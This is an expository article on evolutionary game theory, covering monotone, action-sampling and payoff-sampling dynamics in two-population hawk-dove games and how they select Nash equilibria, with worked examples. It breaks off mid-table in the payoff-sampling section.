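# Nonmonotone sampling dynamics in two-population games and the selection of Nash equilibria

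## Two populations, Nash equilibrium and payoff-monotone dynamics

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviour changes in large populations whose members repeatedly play a game. Biologists developed it to explain animal conflict, and economists adapted it to study people who learn from experience or copy one another. Most of its models assume that an action spreads when its payoff is higher than the alternative's. Sampling dynamics drop this assumption. Agents choose an action after seeing a small sample, either of opponents' actions or of the payoffs from each action. A small sample can easily mislead, and when enough agents are misled in the same direction, an action spreads even though its current payoff is lower. Economists call such dynamics nonmonotone.

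Consider two large populations, such as buyers and sellers, in which each agent plays only against members of the other population. The main question is whether nonmonotone rules lead the populations to a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only their own action, and which equilibrium they reach if the game has several. For rules under which actions with higher payoffs always spread, theorists have had fairly precise answers for decades, and one small game illustrates most of them.

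### A buyer and a seller

A game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff to every player for every combination of actions. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2022), in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, use the example of a buyer and a seller who bargain over a house. Each can be a "hawk", who insists on a favourable price, or a "dove", who accepts a less favourable price in order to close the deal. With the buyer's payoff written first, the game looks like this:

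| | Seller: hawk | Seller: dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer: hawk** | 0, 0 | 1+g, 1−l |
| **Buyer: dove** | 1−l, 1+g | 1, 1 |

Two doves agree on an even price and earn 1 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk earns 1 + g and the dove earns 1 − l, where g and l both lie between 0 and 1. Two hawks earn 0 each, because their bargaining will probably break down. In the standard version, g equals l, so the hawk gains what the dove gives up. Biologists describe this version with a resource of value V and a fight of cost C, which gives g = l = V/C.

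An action is a best response to an opponent's behaviour if no other action earns more against it. Against a dove, hawk earns 1+g and dove earns 1, so hawk is the best response. Against a hawk, hawk earns 0 and dove earns 1−l, so dove is the best response. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by deviating alone. Hawk-dove has two pure equilibria, in which neither player randomises. In one, the buyer plays hawk and the seller plays dove, and in the other the roles are reversed. Both are strict, meaning that a player who deviates alone loses by it. When the buyer is the hawk, the buyer would lose g by deviating and the seller would lose 1−l.

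There is one more equilibrium, in which both players randomise. Suppose the seller plays hawk with probability p. The buyer then expects

- (1+g)(1−p) from hawk,
- (1−l)p + (1−p) = 1 − lp from dove.

A buyer will only randomise if the two are equal, which requires g = (1+g−l)p. Write μ for the solution:

μ = g/(1+g−l).

The game is symmetric, so the buyer must also play hawk with probability μ to keep the seller indifferent. In the resulting mixed equilibrium, each player earns 1 − lμ, or (1+g)(1−l)/(1+g−l), which is always less than the 1 that each would earn if both played dove. The equilibrium is not strict, because a player whose opponent plays hawk with probability μ earns the same from either action.

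When g = l = 2/3, the hawk earns 5/3 and the dove 1/3 in a pure equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium, each side plays hawk two times in three, two hawks meet in 4/9 of all encounters, and everyone earns 5/9 on average. The mixed equilibrium avoids the large inequality of the pure ones, but unlike them it wastes payoff when two hawks meet. For all allowed values of g and l, the dove in a pure equilibrium earns less than either player does in the mixed one.

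Static game theory gives little help in deciding which of the three equilibria to expect. As Arigapudi and colleagues point out, all three pass the standard refinements, the extra tests (such as perfection) that theorists use to discard implausible equilibria. This is a large part of the reason for looking at dynamics.

### From two players to two populations

In the population version of the game, a very large population of buyers replaces the single buyer, and an equally large population of sellers replaces the single seller. Agents from the two populations meet at random and play a fixed action until they get a chance to change it. The state of the system is a point (p₁, p₂) in the unit square, where p₁ is the share of buyers who play their first action and p₂ is the share of sellers who play theirs. In hawk-dove, the first action is hawk, so the all-hawk state is (1, 1), the all-dove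 state is (0, 0), and the two pure equilibria are (1, 0) and (0, 1). States with both shares strictly between 0 and 1 are interior, or mixed. Individuals need not randomise in an interior state, because some can always play hawk while others always play dove.

Agents revise at a constant rate, which one can read either as people reconsidering or as old agents leaving and newcomers taking their places. Let w₁ be the share of revising buyers who choose hawk. During a short interval dt a fraction dt of the buyers revise. Hawks made up a share p₁ of them before and make up a share w₁ afterwards, so the share of hawks changes by (w₁ − p₁)dt. The same reasoning applies to sellers, and the whole dynamic is

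dp₁/dt = w₁ − p₁ and dp₂/dt = w₂ − p₂.

If agents revised at some other constant rate, both right-hand sides would be multiplied by that rate, so the populations would follow the same paths at a different speed. The response functions w₁ and w₂ contain all the assumptions about how agents choose. In the best-response dynamic, the introductory case in Arigapudi and Heller's (2025) *Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, revising agents know the current state exactly and choose the action with the highest payoff. Then w₁ is 1 when p₂ is below μ and 0 when p₂ is above it. The equation is the same under sampling rules, but with a different w.

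A state is stationary if w₁ = p₁ and w₂ = p₂, so that revising agents reproduce the behaviour they find. Stationarity alone says little about what one should expect to observe, since real populations suffer small shocks all the time. The relevant property is stability, and it comes in two strengths:

- A stationary state is Lyapunov stable if populations that start close enough to it stay close. More exactly, for every neighbourhood U of the state there is a neighbourhood V inside U such that a path starting in V never leaves U. A stationary state without this property is unstable.
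- It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, all paths from some neighbourhood converge to it, so that the populations return after any small disturbance.

### Why one population differs from two

In hawk-dove, the same payoff table gives opposite predictions depending on whether the players come from one population or two, which has confused many readers of this literature.

In a single population with no roles, everyone meets everyone, and p is the share of hawks. Hawk has a higher payoff than dove exactly when p is below μ. If the action with the higher payoff spreads, p rises when it is below μ and falls when it is above, so the population converges to the mixed equilibrium from every interior start. The feedback is negative because additional hawks make playing hawk less attractive in their own population.

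When buyers and sellers are separate populations, the payoff to each strategy depends on what the other side plays. If more buyers play hawk, dove becomes more attractive to sellers. As more sellers play dove, hawk becomes more attractive to buyers, so the share of hawks among buyers rises further. The mixed equilibrium is still stationary, but a small difference between the two populations tends to grow until one side consists of hawks and the other of doves.

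The deciding factor is whether agents can condition their action on a role. Buyers and sellers can, and so can two animals contesting a resource if each notices who arrived first. Arigapudi and colleagues observe that one could also keep a single population and give its members four role-conditioned strategies: hawk in both roles, dove in both, hawk only as Player 1, and hawk only as Player 2. The results are then essentially those of the two-population model. Without roles, a single population cannot reach the pure equilibria, because they require the two players to act differently and nothing determines which player takes which action.

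### Hawk-dove as a coordination game

In a two-population model, hawk-dove becomes a coordination game when one side's actions are renamed. Each player's best response in a coordination game is to match the opponent's action, whereas the best response to a hawk in hawk-dove is to be a dove. Because the names of actions carry no meaning in a two-population model, we can call hawk a₁ and dove b₁ for the buyer, and dove a₂ and hawk b₂ for the seller. The two strict equilibria are then (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), and the players match in both.

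The payoffs can also take a simpler form. What matters for a best response is the difference between a player's payoffs from her two actions against a given action of the opponent. One can therefore subtract a constant from both of the buyer's payoffs in a column, or from both of the seller's payoffs in a row, and divide all of one player's payoffs by a positive number, without altering any best response. Against a₂ (a dovish seller) the buyer earns 1+g from a₁ and 1 from b₁; subtracting 1 leaves g and 0. Against b₂ (a hawkish seller) the buyer earns 0 and 1−l. Dividing by 1−l turns the buyer's four payoffs into g/(1−l), 0, 0 and 1. The same steps for the seller, with division by g, give (1−l)/g, 0, 0 and 1. The result is the standard form that Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2025), in *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination*, use for every two-action game with two strict equilibria:

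| | Seller: a₂ (dove) | Seller: b₂ (hawk) |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer: a₁ (hawk)** | u₁, u₂ | 0, 0 |
| **Buyer: b₁ (dove)** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here u₁ = g/(1−l) and u₂ = (1−l)/g = 1/u₁. (Renaming the buyer's actions instead of the seller's swaps the two values.) Unless g + l = 1, one value is above 1 and the other is below, so in this form the players prefer different equilibria. Game theorists call such games battles of the sexes.

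In the original payoffs, both players always prefer to be the hawk. The standard form can reverse this ranking. If g + l is less than 1, then u₁ is below 1 and the buyer appears to prefer the equilibrium in which she is the dove. This happens because subtracting constants preserves best responses but not a player's ranking of outcomes that differ in the opponent's action. It is safer to read u₁ as the ratio of two losses. The first is the buyer's loss from deviating from the first equilibrium, g, and it is divided by her loss from deviating from the second, 1−l.

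For the same reason, the simplification is harmless only for rules that respond to payoff differences against the same opponents. An agent who compares hawk's payoffs in some encounters with dove's payoffs in others responds to the payoffs themselves, so modeling her requires the original payoff table, though renaming the actions is harmless under any rule.

Two players miscoordinate when their actions do not form a pure equilibrium. In hawk-dove, this happens when two hawks meet and lose the deal, but also when two doves meet, even though they still make a deal. At the mixed equilibrium with g = l = 2/3, 5/9 of all encounters are miscoordinated, with 4/9 between hawks and 1/9 between doves. In the renamed game, p₂ is the share of sellers who play a₂, the dove action.

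### Monotone dynamics and the replicator equation

A dynamic for a two-action game is monotone if the share of an action rises exactly when that action pays more than the alternative. Oprea and others call this property "sign preserving". It fixes the direction of change but not its speed. The several competing definitions of monotonicity for games with more than two actions all coincide when there are only two.

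In hawk-dove, the amount by which hawk out-earns dove for a buyer is

(1+g)(1−p₂) − (1−lp₂) = g − (1+g−l)p₂,

which is positive when p₂ is below μ and negative when p₂ is above. Under any monotone dynamic, then, the share of hawkish buyers rises when fewer than μ of the sellers are hawks and falls when more than μ are. The same holds for sellers with p₁ in place of p₂.

The best-known monotone dynamic is the replicator dynamic. It makes the growth rate of each action equal to the difference between that action's payoff and the average payoff in its population. For two actions this works out to

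dp₁/dt = p₁(1−p₁)[g − (1+g−l)p₂],

with the corresponding equation for p₂. Its origin is biological, with payoffs standing for offspring, but imitation produces it too. Suppose a revising buyer looks at one randomly chosen fellow buyer. If that buyer uses the other action and the other action currently pays more, she switches with a probability equal to the payoff advantage. Such meetings between a hawk and a dove occur in proportion to p₁(1−p₁), and the equation follows. The factor p₁(1−p₁) also means that an action nobody uses can never appear, since there is nobody to copy. All four corners of the square are therefore stationary under the replicator dynamic, including the all-hawk and all-dove corners, which are not Nash equilibria.

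### Why play ends at a pure equilibrium

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, give a geometric argument for monotone dynamics in general, then test its predictions in the laboratory. The vertical line p₁ = μ and the horizontal line p₂ = μ cross at the mixed equilibrium and divide the unit square into four rectangles. Inside each rectangle, neither payoff advantage changes sign, so monotonicity determines the direction of movement.

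| Hawkish buyers | Hawkish sellers | Share of hawkish buyers | Share of hawkish sellers | Where paths go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below μ | below μ | rises | rises | out of the rectangle |
| above μ | above μ | falls | falls | out of the rectangle |
| above μ | below μ | rises | falls | to (1, 0) |
| below μ | above μ | falls | rises | to (0, 1) |

When many buyers and few sellers are hawkish, the buyers become more hawkish and the sellers less so, which moves the state further from both dividing lines. The state therefore stays in this rectangle and converges to the corner (1, 0). In the mirror-image rectangle, it converges to (0, 1). When both populations start below μ, both become more hawkish until one crosses μ and the state enters one of these two rectangles. When both start above μ, they become more dovish until the same thing happens.

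The populations must also not stall on the way, and Oprea and colleagues rule this out by requiring the ratio of adjustment speed to payoff advantage to stay within fixed bounds. A path that hits the crossing point of the two lines exactly converges to the mixed equilibrium instead. Under the replicator dynamic, this happens only when the two populations start with equal shares of hawks. Those states form the diagonal of the square, which has no area, so the populations reach a pure equilibrium from "almost every" start. Oprea and colleagues worked with hawk-dove, but Arigapudi and colleagues note that the proof extends to all two-action coordination games.

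The argument also shows that all monotone dynamics lead to the same corner if they start in the same rectangle without an exit. If the start lies in one of the other two rectangles, the outcome can depend on how fast each population revises. For example, if half of the buyers and 30 per cent of the sellers start as hawks under the best-response dynamic with μ = 2/3, both shares rise towards 1. The buyers' share passes 2/3 first, after about 0.41 units of time. The sellers' share then starts to fall, and the buyers end up as the hawks. If sellers revise three times as fast as buyers, the dynamic is still monotone, but from the same starting state the sellers' share passes 2/3 first, after about 0.25 units of time, when the buyers' share is only 61 per cent. The sellers then end up as the hawks.

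Linearising the replicator dynamic confirms this behaviour near the equilibria. At (1, 0), small deviations shrink at rate g among buyers and 1−l among sellers. These rates equal the payoff losses from deviating that make the equilibrium strict. At the mixed equilibrium, the eigenvalues are ±g(1−l)/(1+g−l), so deviations shrink in one direction and grow in the other, making it an unstable saddle point.

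Under the replicator dynamic, no interior stationary state is asymptotically stable in any game between several populations, including hawk-dove. Arigapudi and colleagues credit this result to Ritzberger and Weibull (1995), in *Evolutionary Selection in Normal–Form Games*. The result can be derived directly for two populations with two actions each. A buyer's payoffs depend on what sellers do and not on what other buyers do, so hawk's advantage for buyers depends on p₂ but not p₁. Dividing both replicator equations by the positive quantity p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂) changes the speed along each path but not the path itself. The rescaled velocity of p₁ depends only on p₂, and that of p₂ only on p₁, so the flow preserves area. It can stretch or bend a small patch of starting states but cannot shrink it, whereas asymptotic stability would require a whole patch to contract to a point. A working-paper version,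 Ritzberger and Weibull (1993), in *Evolutionary Selection in Normal Form Games*, describes it as already known that virtually only strict equilibria are asymptotically stable under aggregate monotonic selection dynamics, a family that includes the replicator dynamic.

Applied to the housing market, these results predict that a convention should emerge in which every deal goes through and one side takes most of the surplus. But Arigapudi and colleagues remark that casual observation suggests buyers and sellers tend to divide the surplus fairly evenly and bargaining often fails. This is a good reason to ask how much the prediction depends on the assumption that agents respond correctly to current payoffs, though it is not strong evidence against monotone dynamics.

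### Three questions about selection

A dynamic can "select Nash equilibria" in at least three senses, and it may do so in one sense but not another.

An interior rest point of a payoff-monotone dynamic is a Nash equilibrium almost by definition, because if neither action is gaining ground, the two must earn the same payoff in both populations. A rest point on the boundary need not be a Nash equilibrium, as the all-hawk corner of the replicator dynamic shows, but those that are not are unstable. Hofbauer and Sigmund's *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2003) collects the general facts for the one-population replicator equation under the name "folk theorem": every Nash equilibrium is a rest point, every strict one is asymptotically stable, and any rest point that is stable, or that attracts a path from the interior, is a Nash equilibrium. None of the converses holds. When agents respond to small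 samples, the argument from equal payoffs fails, because revising agents can reproduce the current shares even though one action has the higher payoff.

In hawk-dove, play reaches a rest point. In matching pennies, where one player wants the actions to match and the other wants them to differ, monotonicity implies only that the populations circulate around the mixed equilibrium. Oprea and colleagues note that the paths may spiral inwards, form closed loops or spiral outwards, depending on speeds that monotonicity does not determine. In rock-scissors-paper under the replicator dynamic, for some payoffs every interior path except the equilibrium itself moves out towards the boundary and cycles there. According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, every reasonable adjustment process fails to reach a Nash equilibrium in some game.

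When a game has several equilibria, which one play reaches under monotone dynamics depends on the starting state. In a two-action game with two strict equilibria, each equilibrium has a rectangle of starting states that no monotone dynamic can leave, even if that equilibrium is bad for everyone. A rule that leads to the same strict equilibrium from almost every starting state must therefore let an action spread, at least in some states, while it has a lower payoff than the alternative.

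## Best responses to a small sample of opponents' actions

Action sampling differs from the best-response dynamic only in what a revising agent responds to. She still knows the payoffs and chooses a best response, but she responds to the observed behaviour of a few opponents instead of the behaviour of the whole opposing population. Economists also call the result sampling best-response dynamics.

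The idea that players best respond to a small sample of opponents' actions has two origins. Sandholm (2001), in *Almost global convergence to p-dominant equilibrium*, proposed it as a dynamic, arguing that precise information about a population's behaviour is often difficult or costly to obtain. Osborne and Rubinstein (2003), in *Sampling Equilibrium, with an Application to Strategic Voting*, started from the static question of which patterns of behaviour would reproduce themselves if everyone responded to a small sample of them.

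### The rule

Take a buyer in the hawk-dove game who gets a chance to revise and whose sample size is k.

1. She draws k sellers at random and sees which action each of them currently plays.
2. She counts the hawks among them. Call this number X.
3. She compares the share of hawks in her sample, X/k, with the threshold μ = g/(1+g−l).
4. If the share is below μ she becomes a hawk, and otherwise she becomes a dove.

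Against the k sellers in her sample, the buyer would earn (1+g)(k−X) in total by playing hawk and k − lX by playing dove. Hawk's total is larger exactly when gk > (1+g−l)X, or equivalently when X/k < μ. She therefore compares her estimate, X/k, with the threshold at which a fully informed buyer would be indifferent. If the two totals are equal, she plays dove. Arigapudi and colleagues adopt this rule for simplicity, and other ways of breaking ties give qualitatively the same results.

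The buyer judges both actions against the same sampled sellers, so the standard coordination form of the game gives the same dynamic as the original payoff table. The buyer samples current behaviour, which Sandholm contrasts with models in which players consult an incomplete memory of past play.

Oyama, Sandholm and Tercieux (2015), in *Sampling best response dynamics and deterministic equilibrium selection*, point out that under action sampling, agents switch only to actions that are optimal in some state of the population. An action that does worse than another against every possible opponent therefore dies out. Agents can still make mistakes, but only by choosing actions that would be optimal if their sample were accurate.

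### The response function

Let p be the share of hawks in the opposing population. Since the population is very large, each sampled opponent is a hawk with probability p, independently of the others, and X has a binomial distribution. The probability of seeing exactly j hawks is

C(k, j) pʲ(1−p)ᵏ⁻ʲ,

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to pick j opponents out of k. Let m be the largest whole number strictly below kμ. An agent chooses hawk if she sees m hawks or fewer, so the share of revising agents who choose hawk is

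wₖ(p) = Σ C(k, j) pʲ(1−p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, m.

This is a polynomial of degree k that falls steadily from 1 at p = 0 to 0 at p = 1. Under the best-response dynamic, the whole drop occurs at μ. Sampling makes the drop gradual, so some agents choose the wrong action on both sides of μ.

People differ in how much they know. An investor who has bought twenty houses has seen more sellers than a first-time buyer has. If a share θ(k) of revising agents have sample size k, the response function is the weighted average

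w(p) = Σ θ(k) wₖ(p), summed over all sample sizes k.

In Oyama and colleagues' version, each agent draws a new sample size at random whenever it revises its action. Alternatively, each agent can have a permanent sample size. The equation for the population is the same in both cases, as long as agents with large and small samples revise equally often.

### A better action that loses ground

Let g = l = 1/4, so that μ is also 1/4, and let everyone sample three opponents. One hawk in a sample of three is a share of 1/3, which is already above the threshold. A revising agent therefore chooses hawk only if she sees no hawks at all, and

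w(p) = (1−p)³.

Now suppose that 20 per cent of sellers are hawks. A hawkish buyer's average payoff is 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.00, and a dovish buyer's is 1 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.95. Because hawk has the higher payoff, the share of hawkish buyers would rise under any monotone dynamic. Under action sampling, however, only a fraction 0.8³ = 0.512, or 51.2 per cent, of revising buyers choose hawk. If 70 per cent of buyers are currently hawks, the buyers leaving include a larger share of hawks than those replacing them, so the share of hawks falls at a rate of 0.70 − 0.512 = 0.188 per unit of time.

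Sampling can also make hawk spread when dove earns more. When 30 per cent of sellers play hawk, a hawkish buyer earns 0.875 and a dovish one 0.925, yet 34.3 per cent of revising buyers choose hawk. If only 20 per cent of buyers were hawks to begin with, that share rises.

Whether monotonicity is violated depends on the current shares as well as on the mistakes. If 40 per cent of buyers had been hawks in the first example, the same 51.2 per cent would have raised the share of hawks, as monotonicity requires. The share of hawkish buyers moves the wrong way in about 16 per cent of the unit square of states.

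Monotonicity can fail even when most players are well informed. Suppose that nine buyers in ten know the exact share of hawkish sellers and the tenth samples three sellers. If 20 per cent of sellers play hawk, 95.1 per cent of revising buyers choose hawk, so a hawk share of 97 per cent among buyers would fall. The region in which monotonicity fails is much thinner than before.

### Why the errors do not cancel

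One might expect sampling mistakes to wash out in a large population, since some buyers will see too many hawks and others too few. The estimates do wash out. Here are the samples that buyers draw when 20 per cent of sellers are hawks:

| Hawks in the sample | Share of revising buyers | Estimated share of hawks | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.2% | 0% | hawk |
| 1 | 38.4% | 33% | dove |
| 2 | 9.6% | 67% | dove |
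| 3 | 0.8% | 100% | dove |

The average estimate is exactly 20 per cent, although no individual buyer's estimate is correct, because a sample of three cannot produce that figure. The buyers who saw no hawks still choose the better action, since their estimate of zero is on the same side of the threshold as the true share. The other 48.8 per cent overestimate the share of hawks enough to cross the threshold, and choose dove when hawk gives the higher payoff. Unless the two actions tie, only one is better in any given state, so all buyers who choose wrongly choose the same action.

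Errors do cancel in a model from *Statistical Inference in Games* (Salant and Cherry, 2020). Each person in a large population decides whether to take an action, such as driving to work. The action's cost f(α) depends on the share α of people who take it, and people's private benefits from it are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Among people who estimate that share as z, a fraction 1 − f(z) find the action worthwhile. If f is a straight line, averaging this fraction over all samples gives exactly 1 − f(α), the fraction that would act with full information. Many people still choose wrongly, but the number who drive but should not equals the number who stay at home but should drive, so total participation is the same as in the Nash equilibrium.

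This works because the response is linear in the estimate. In hawk-dove, all buyers have the same payoffs, so their response jumps at μ, and estimates that are correct on average do not produce the correct average behaviour.

### Sampling equilibrium

Osborne and Rubinstein define a sampling equilibrium as a distribution of actions for each type of player with the following property: if players draw samples from these distributions and respond to them, their responses have the same distributions again. For buyers and sellers, this means

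p₁ = w(p₂) and p₂ = w(p₁),

which is also the condition for a stationary state of action sampling. At least one such state exists in every game they consider, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The players are boundedly rational in a specific sense. They treat the sample as the true distribution and ignore the possibility that chance has made it unrepresentative.

Both pure Nash equilibria of hawk-dove are sampling equilibria. If all buyers are hawks and all sellers are doves, every sample matches the opponents' actual play, so everyone responds correctly. There is also exactly one symmetric sampling equilibrium, because w falls from 1 to 0 as p rises from 0 to 1, so the two are equal exactly once. With g = l = 1/4 and samples of three, the equilibrium condition is p = (1−p)³, which gives p ≈ 0.318, compared with p = 0.25 in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

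| | Mixed Nash equilibrium | Symmetric sampling equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hawks | 0.250 | 0.318 |
| Payoff to hawk | 0.938 | 0.853 |
| Payoff to dove | 0.938 | 0.921 |
| Encounters between two hawks | 6.3% | 10.1% |
| Average payoff | 0.938 | 0.899 |

In the sampling equilibrium, dove has a distinctly higher payoff than hawk, but hawks do not disappear. In 31.8 per cent of cases, a revising agent happens to sample three doves, concludes that the other population mostly plays dove, and becomes a hawk. These new hawks exactly replace those who leave. The state is a rest point, but it is unstable if everyone samples three actions, so populations that start slightly away from it drift further off.

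Osborne and Rubinstein apply sampling equilibrium to an election among a left, a centre and a right candidate. Each voter asks two others how they will vote. A supporter of the left switches to the centre if one of the two backs the centre and the other backs the right, since the sample then suggests a close race between those candidates. A supporter of the right likewise switches if one backs the centre and the other backs the left, and supporters of the centre always vote for the centre. There is a unique sampling equilibrium. If left and right have equal support, the centrist wins whenever the centre's own supporters make up more than one seventh of voters. In the standard Nash analysis, nearly any outcome can be an equilibrium, because a single vote almost never matters once voters know how everyone else will vote.

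### One observation, and many

With k = 1, an agent simply plays the best response to the one opponent she sees: hawk against a dove and dove against a hawk, whatever g and l are. So w(p) = 1 − p, and

dp₁/dt = dp₂/dt = 1 − p₁ − p₂.

Both shares move at the same speed until they add up to 1, then stop. If half of the buyers and 30 per cent of the sellers start as hawks, the shares settle at 60 and 40 per cent. Every point on the line p₁ + p₂ = 1 is a sampling equilibrium, including both pure equilibria, and payoffs do not affect which one the populations reach. In a coordination game within a single population, every state is stationary by the same reasoning, as Arigapudi and colleagues note. Sandholm calls evolution with k = 1 "essentially random" because, in a finite population, the share of an action wanders with no tendency to rise or fall. Sandholm's theorem therefore covers only k ≥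 2.

By the law of large numbers, if p is below μ, the share of hawks in almost every large sample is also below μ. As k grows, w(p) therefore approaches 1 for p below μ and, by the same reasoning, 0 for p above μ. The response function approaches that of the best-response dynamic, and the symmetric sampling equilibrium approaches the mixed Nash equilibrium, but this convergence is slow and unsteady. The next table again uses g = l = 1/4, with sample sizes at which no tie can occur.

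| Sample size k | Chooses hawk after seeing at most | Share choosing hawk when p = 0.2 | Symmetric sampling equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 hawks | 80% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 hawks | 64% | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0 hawks | 51% | 0.32 |
| 5 | 1 hawk | 74% | 0.38 |
| 21 | 5 hawks | 77% | 0.31 |
| 101 | 25 hawks | 90% | 0.28 |

When 20 per cent of opponents are hawks, the best response is hawk, but agents with three observations choose it less often than agents with one. Up to k = 3, a single hawk in the sample makes an agent play dove, and a larger sample is more likely to contain one. Her choice improves only when the sample is large enough that one hawk no longer has this effect. The equilibrium changes irregularly with k for the same reason. Once k is large, its distance from 0.25 shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k, so halving the distance takes about four times as many observations.

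Salant and Cherry find a much more orderly pattern in their model. If the cost is f(α) = α⁴ and people treat the share in their sample as the true share, the equilibrium share of people who act is 0.50 with one observation, about 0.60 with two and 0.64 with three, against 0.72 in the Nash equilibrium. They prove that each extra observation brings the equilibrium closer to Nash whenever the cost is increasing, convex and nonlinear, under some conditions on how people draw inferences. The spread of private benefits in their model smooths the response, whereas hawk-dove with identical payoffs has a single threshold, which a small sample can only approximate crudely.

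### Other ways of reading a sample

So far, agents have used the share of hawks in the sample as their maximum-likelihood estimate. A more sophisticated agent would hold a distribution of beliefs around that estimate. Salant and Cherry model this with an inference procedure, a rule that assigns a belief about the population to every possible sample and puts more weight on high shares when the sample contains more of the action. The stationary outcome is then a "sampling equilibrium with statistical inference". They also suggest that the sample could consist of a few imperfect memories of similar encounters instead of fresh observations.

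A procedure is unbiased in their sense if the average of the agent's belief always equals the share in the sample. Maximum likelihood is unbiased, and so is a procedure in which the agent starts from complete ignorance and spreads her belief around the sample share. In hawk-dove, payoffs are linear in the share of hawks, so an agent's best response depends only on the average of her belief, however uncertain she is. All unbiased procedures therefore lead to the same choices, and Arigapudi and colleagues' results hold for every one of them.

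Bayesian updating from a proper prior is biased, since the prior always pulls the estimate towards itself. This can matter a great deal when samples are small. Suppose an agent initially believes that every share of hawks is equally likely. After seeing X hawks among k opponents, her average belief is (X+1)/(k+2). With one observation this is either 1/3 or 2/3, and both exceed the threshold of 1/4, so she plays dove whatever she sees. If everyone reasons like this, both populations end up all dove, even though hawk would then earn 1.25 and dove earns 1. The pure Nash equilibria are no longer stationary.

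With three observations, however, her average belief is 1/5 after seeing no hawks and 2/5 after seeing one, so she makes the same choices as before and w(p) is again (1−p)³. The results require the procedure to put each sample on the same side of the threshold as before, which is a weaker condition than unbiasedness. Izquierdo and Izquierdo Millán (2025), in *Statistical inference in games*, state one half of this for the general case: if inference is unbiased, strict Nash equilibria are rest points, although they need not be stable.

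When payoffs are not linear, the spread of beliefs also matters. In the example with cost α⁴, a person who sees one driver and one non-driver believes under maximum likelihood that half the population drives. If she instead considers every share equally likely after that sample, her expected cost is higher, because the cost rises steeply at high shares. The equilibrium share of drivers with two observations then falls from about 0.60 to 0.57.

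Salant and Cherry apply this to a game between two populations, workers and firms, who each decide whether to pay a cost to search for a match. Workers know how many other workers are searching but must estimate the number of firms from a sample, and the reverse holds for firms. The chance of a match rises with participation on the other side, but at a diminishing rate, so overestimates add less to expected payoffs than underestimates take away. As a result, both sides search too little. In one symmetric version with single observations and a matching efficiency of 0.8, 80 per cent of each side search in the Nash equilibrium with positive employment, compared with 64 per cent in the corresponding sampling equilibrium, and employment falls from 64 to 51 per cent. Sampling error lowers activity in both populations here, whereas in the hawk-dove example it raises the share of hawks.

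Sawa and Wu (2023), in *Statistical inference in evolutionary dynamics*, propose a dynamic for two-action games in which people have diverse preferences and use statistical inference. It converges to the set of sampling equilibria with statistical inference, and in anti-coordination games, where the best response is to do the opposite of what others do, it can converge to a unique equilibrium. The uniqueness result applies to hawk-dove games played within a single population. But when buyers and sellers form separate populations, share the same payoffs and use unbiased inference, there are always at least three sampling equilibria, so convergence to the set does not determine which one play reaches.

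In Goncalves (2022), players decide for themselves how long to keep sampling, at a cost, and the resulting equilibrium gives a rationale for Nash equilibrium as the cost vanishes. This partly answers the objection that people who lose by relying on three observations would collect more. They would do so only if the cost of more observations were low and they realised that they needed them.

Danenberg and Spiegler (2025), in *A Representative-Sampling Model of Stochastic Choice*, drop the assumption that agents have equal evidence about each option. In their model, an agent samples the payoffs of two alternatives and has more observations of whichever is chosen more often. The average payoff in a small sample is noisy, so a rarely chosen alternative can look good by chance. This favours the inferior alternative, and how often agents choose it falls extremely slowly as the total sample grows.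 Their agents observe payoffs, not opponents' actions, but the result suggests that a large total sample may not make errors negligible.

Finally, agents may respond imperfectly to their sample. Osawa (2026), in *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, studies a single population whose members estimate payoffs from the actions of k sampled opponents and choose each action with probability proportional to exp(estimated payoff/η), where η measures the noise in their choices. For large samples, this population behaves approximately as if it had full information but played a game with slightly different payoffs. In that game, actions whose estimated payoffs vary more, relative to the others, receive a bonus that Osawa calls a variance premium. With two actions, the premium is larger for the action that fully informed agents would choose less often, so sampling error pushes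 behaviour towards an even split.

For k = 1, Osawa proves that every game of this kind has a unique equilibrium, and that the population converges to it from every starting state. The same holds for k = 2 if there are two actions. With exact best responses, a single-population coordination game with k = 1 has a continuum of stationary states, but any amount of choice noise, however small, leaves only one.

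## Trying each action a few times and keeping the best

An agent who samples her opponents' actions must be able to observe them and must know the payoff from every pair of actions. Someone who has just moved to a new town and needs a road to work knows neither the payoffs nor what other drivers do. She can still try each road once or a few times and then stay with the fastest. *Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1998) uses this commuter to introduce a rule that requires only such trials. She may reject the best road because she tried it on the day of a baseball game. Once she settles on a road, she adds to the traffic that the next newcomer meets.

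This rule is called payoff sampling, and economists also call the resulting dynamics best experienced payoff dynamics. *Stability for Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo, 2019) points out that agents need not know the payoffs, or even that they are playing a game.

### Separate samples

A buyer in the hawk-dove game who revises with sample size k proceeds as follows.

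1. She plays hawk against k randomly drawn sellers and adds up her payoffs.
2. She plays dove against k newly drawn sellers and adds up her payoffs again.
3. She adopts the action with the higher total and keeps it until she next revises.

She could ask other buyers instead of experimenting. Rubinstein (2018), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, describes the case k = 1 as a newcomer interviewing one person about each action. This only works if each action has at least one current user.

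Let X be the number of hawks she meets while playing hawk, and Y the number she meets while playing dove. Hawk wins if

(1+g)(k−X) > k − lY.

The response function w(p) is the probability of this event when X and Y are independent binomial variables, each with k draws and success probability p. Action sampling uses the same inequality with Y equal to X, because the agent judges both actions against the same opponents.

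Suppose that g = l = 2/3, k = 2 and half of the sellers are hawks. Playing hawk then earns 0.83 on average, and playing dove earns 0.67.

| Hawks met while playing hawk | Hawk's total | Hawks met while playing dove | Dove's total | Choice | Share of revising buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.33 | any number | at most 2 | hawk | 25% |
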